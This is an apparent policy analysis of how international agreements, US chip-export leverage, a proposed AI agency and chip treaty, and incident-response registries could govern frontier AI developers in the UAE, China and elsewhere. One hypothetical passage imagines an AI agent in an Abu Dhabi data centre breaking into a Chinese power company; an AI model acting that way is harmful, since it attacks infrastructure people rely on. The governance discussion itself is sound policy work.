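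One weakness of this kind of control is that a developer can keep using chips it already has. A few hundred of Nvidia's top chips could repeat K2 Horizon's main training run, and they would still work after a dispute with the US government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that the most advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations overtake them within years or even months, but this is a problem for companies trying to keep up with Anthropic, not for a developer repeating a run of that size. Brookings recommends that middle powers buy and maintain shared reserves of advanced chips, partly so that no single government can halt their most important projects.

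Newcomers could also use Chinese chips to escape American pressure. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that China was probably many years behind in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But he was defending American policy at the time, and a single training run requires far fewer chips than a competitive cloud business. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists hedging, or using AI from several countries, among four strategies for middle powers. The UAE already hedges to some extent, and Washington can demand less of it the more that hedging succeeds.

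Chinese developers are also hard to control through their suppliers. The United States already restricts what Chinese companies can buy, so it has less left to withhold if Moonshot releases a dangerous model.

The most serious weakness is that a supplier can only pass on rules that exist, and the United States has no general domestic limit on model releases to extend to the UAE. If it imposed one only on foreign developers, the UAE would have a strong reason to look for other chip suppliers. Dependence on American chips could make a Gulf signature unnecessary for a few years, but the countries leading in AI would still need an agreement among themselves.

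### What governments have agreed so far

The existing arrangements mostly involve discussion, supply chains or a company's internal controls. Only the proposals in the last two rows would let outsiders check how a developer trains its models.

| Instrument | Who takes part | What they promise | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue | the two governments | to discuss risks and set up a channel for incidents | no checks announced |
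| White House accord | Trump and six American companies | internal controls | outside auditors |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | to cooperate on secure supply chains for AI | mainly diplomatic pressure |
| UN panel and dialogue | experts and UN member states | to assess the science and discuss policy | no power to inspect |
| International AI Agency (proposed) | probably American allies first | common safety standards for frontier training | company reports, remote monitoring, later inspections |
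| Secure Chips Agreement (proposed) | chip-producing countries, then buyers | to sell top chips only to countries that meet the standards | chip registry and random audits |

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At a summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November.

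Before the two leaders met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected their countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the talks were also meant to establish the incident channel.

The meeting produced few firm results. Trump told reporters that minimal safeguards would be good, but that he and Xi hadn't discussed what they would be, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent presented one firmer outcome, an understanding that neither country would launch a major military operation without a human involved. It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange due that month or finished setting up the channel. The leaders are expected to meet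 again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

A treaty looks distant. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that at the summit Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that Trump also said the United States would not permit any "globalist" regulation of AI. He had told CBS News that he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want to put America in a "deep second position", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal* (2026). Trump's concern about falling behind matches the leader's reasoning in the race model and does not involve Abu Dhabi.

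The Gulf could matter sooner for the incident channel. Suppose an AI agent running in an Abu Dhabi data centre broke into a Chinese power company. Beijing might see American chips and an American cloud operator and suspect Washington. American officials could answer the call, but only G42 could quickly inspect the machines and identify who was using them. The UAE therefore needs a contact point on the channel even if it never joins an agreement that limits models.

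The White House accord is voluntary and includes no foreign developers. Six companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The signatories include Anthropic and OpenAI, the two closest rivals at the top of the index.

The UAE and South Korea both belong to Pax Silica, so the United States already has a diplomatic group that includes two of the newcomers' governments. The group deals with minerals, chips, energy and infrastructure more than with dangerous models. In July 2026 China launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter saying that countries can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict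 with Washington's. Reuters, which obtained the letter, could not determine whether the department would send it. If Washington took that position, a Gulf state might have to turn down a Chinese-led safety project it wanted to join.

The United Nations has the widest membership. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites a General Assembly resolution that created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The report, written largely by Chinese institutions with some foreign experts, calls for a worldwide system centred on the UN. It argues that differences in countries' development and priorities have held back cooperation, and that technology controls make this worse. The panel could help governments agree on the evidence, but it can't stop a training run, and the American president has just rejected the idea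 of global rules.

### An agency and a chip treaty

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes the most detailed of the proposals for checking developers. His International AI Agency would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear material, inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear energy. It would do the same three jobs for frontier models.

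He expects the agency to grow in stages. National institutes would test models and share their methods, and governments would turn the best methods into common standards. The agency would then compare companies' published promises with what they did, monitor data centres remotely and eventually inspect some of them. An inspector might check randomly chosen chips for tampering without seeing the model they were training.

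For the Gulf, it matters whether the agency inspects individual projects or only certifies governments. Belfield's agency could send its own inspectors to the data centre. A rival proposal would instead certify each country's rules, as international bodies do in aviation and shipping. That would be cheaper, but in Abu Dhabi it would mean trusting a regulator whose members run the developers.

The Secure Chips Agreement would help the agency enforce its standards. The agreement's members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met those standards. The essential members would be the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control the main steps of production. Reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, could be enough to start a registry of who owns the chips.

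Later chips could be built to slow down or stop unless a digital certificate is regularly renewed. This would solve the problem of stockpiles, at least for new chips. But it would also let a foreign body switch off an Emirati data centre, perhaps in the middle of a war, so Abu Dhabi would probably refuse to buy them if it had an alternative.

Belfield says the UAE and Saudi Arabia could resent such limits, and that critics could call the system unfair, as they do the treaty that lets a few countries keep nuclear weapons. Washington has since made the problem harder by letting G42 buy chips without individual licences, because it would now have to withdraw a privilege rather than offer one.

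Belfield thinks the proposed agency would probably start without China, because of the rivalry with the United States, Chinese anger over the chip controls and fears of espionage. China, the closest competitor outside the agency, would then be free to continue development, which would remove most of the benefit in the race model.

Belfield also assumes that dangerous models will need enormous amounts of computation, and sets the threshold for extra scrutiny at 10²⁶ operations. By the rough estimate used earlier, the main training run for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took about an eighth of that, and K2 Horizon's took about a thirty-sixth. He accepts that his plans would make less sense if better methods reduced the need for computation. For open models, that has already happened to some extent, so the parties to an agreement would need to test what models can do as well as count chips.

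### What the members could enforce at home

An international agreement means little if the governments that sign it can't make their own developers comply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined whether governments could do so in the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions where no developer had trained a frontier model by 30 July 2026. The survey also sets the frontier at about 10²⁶ operations.

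The team looked for rules in four areas: assessing severe risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. It recorded each provision separately, noted whether it was legally binding, and counted a missing rule as a finding.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had rules or guidance in at least three of the four areas, and eleven had some in all four. But only five had more than one provision in every area, and only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction had a binding rule requiring developers of general-purpose models to test them.

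Most existing duties fall on companies that use AI rather than those that train it. Bans on particular uses of AI were nearly four times as common as bans on particular capabilities. A government that bans only certain uses could punish a fraudster who used a model, but it might have no power to stop the model's release. Almost all the testing bodies in the survey also lacked the power to act on their results.

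These findings weaken the case for a broad treaty that relies on national enforcement. If twenty governments promised to test frontier models, most would need new laws before they could keep that promise. Schwab and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that countries can close many of these gaps without waiting for an international agreement on which abilities to forbid. The UAE could do so unusually fast because so few people make its decisions, but the law would need an enforcer whom those people couldn't overrule.

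### When prevention fails

Company safety frameworks don't fill the gap either, partly because they concentrate on preventing accidents. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that they include too little on how companies and governments would respond together after something goes wrong. A company pays for its own preparations, but most of the benefit goes to others, so it tends to prepare too little.

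If someone stole model weights from Stargate UAE, OpenAI would know what the model could do, Oracle would have the access records, and G42 would control the building. Emirati police could arrest a suspect, and American officials might want to warn other governments. Even if each organisation had its own sensible plan, they could lose a day arguing about who should shut down the servers.

Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies, cloud operators and government agencies would record in advance how they would respond to a set of hypothetical emergencies. Each plan would specify an action, what triggers it and which resources are ready for it. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts, and rehearsals would test the plans. Participants might earn easier access to government contracts or public computing power, or lose a deposit if they failed to act as promised.

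Rivals could start with planning for disasters more easily than with a limit on training, because they would not have to agree on how likely each disaster is. Detailed plans could also help an attacker, so Mengesha would let the authority restrict who reads them. G42 should take part from the start because it controls a site that will hold other companies' models. MBZUAI's own models are too weak to make its participation urgent.

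Mengesha also describes how an outsider could weaken the leaders' promises. Anthropic has said it could lower a required safeguard if another developer passed the same capability threshold without that safeguard. A newcomer outside the agreement could therefore give every member an excuse to weaken its own safeguards. No Gulf model is near such a threshold, but an agreement should cover Gulf developers before one reaches it.

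### Start small or include everyone?

The case for starting with only the United States and China is mainly practical. They could negotiate limits that match what their developers can do, and each would get something valuable from the other. If dozens of countries had to approve the agreement, those without frontier developers could ask for money, chips or trade concessions in return for signing, even though their participation would barely affect the risk. Trump has rejected global rules but has been willing to discuss safeguards with Xi.

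A broad agreement would have more legitimacy and would leave no haven for careless developers outside it. Countries that help to write rules also have fewer reasons to resent them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a warning about leaving countries out. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven countries from outside the organisation took part in the negotiations, but none was in Africa or in South or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers only after the text was final.

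Nuclear history offers some support for starting small. The International Atomic Energy Agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the agency much of its force, came about a decade after its founding, and the model agreement for inspections came later still. The agency now has 178 members. But in AI, where open models trail closed ones by months, an agreement that takes ten years to widen will fail to cover several generations of dangerous models.

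Whether an agreement has to include the newcomers at first depends on what its members promise. Agreements to share incident reports and test methods should include many countries from the start, because each new member makes them more useful and a careless one can do only limited damage. Limits on training or release should begin with the United States and China, but the first text should state when other countries must join and on what terms.

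A clear trigger for newcomers' duties would help. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared catastrophe, and cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was enough. For newcomers, the trigger could be a planned training run above 10²⁶ operations, or an open model likely to be the first with a dangerous ability. The 35,000 chips authorised for G42 could complete a 10²⁶-operation run in about 33 days, so the duties have to begin when a developer plans the run. If they began when it announced the model, the other members would have almost no time to react.

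Abu Dhabi would also need a reason to accept. The members could offer reliable access to chips, a vote on later changes to the rules and help with testing. In return, MBZUAI and G42 would follow the same release rules as OpenAI and Moonshot. They might find shared rules easier to defend at home than a condition Washington attached to a chip sale.

If China refused to sign, a Gulf state's signature could not make up for its absence. An agreement between the United States, its allies and the UAE could still improve incident response and the protection of model weights. But it would be much less likely to persuade American companies to slow down, because China's Moonshot would remain free to catch up.
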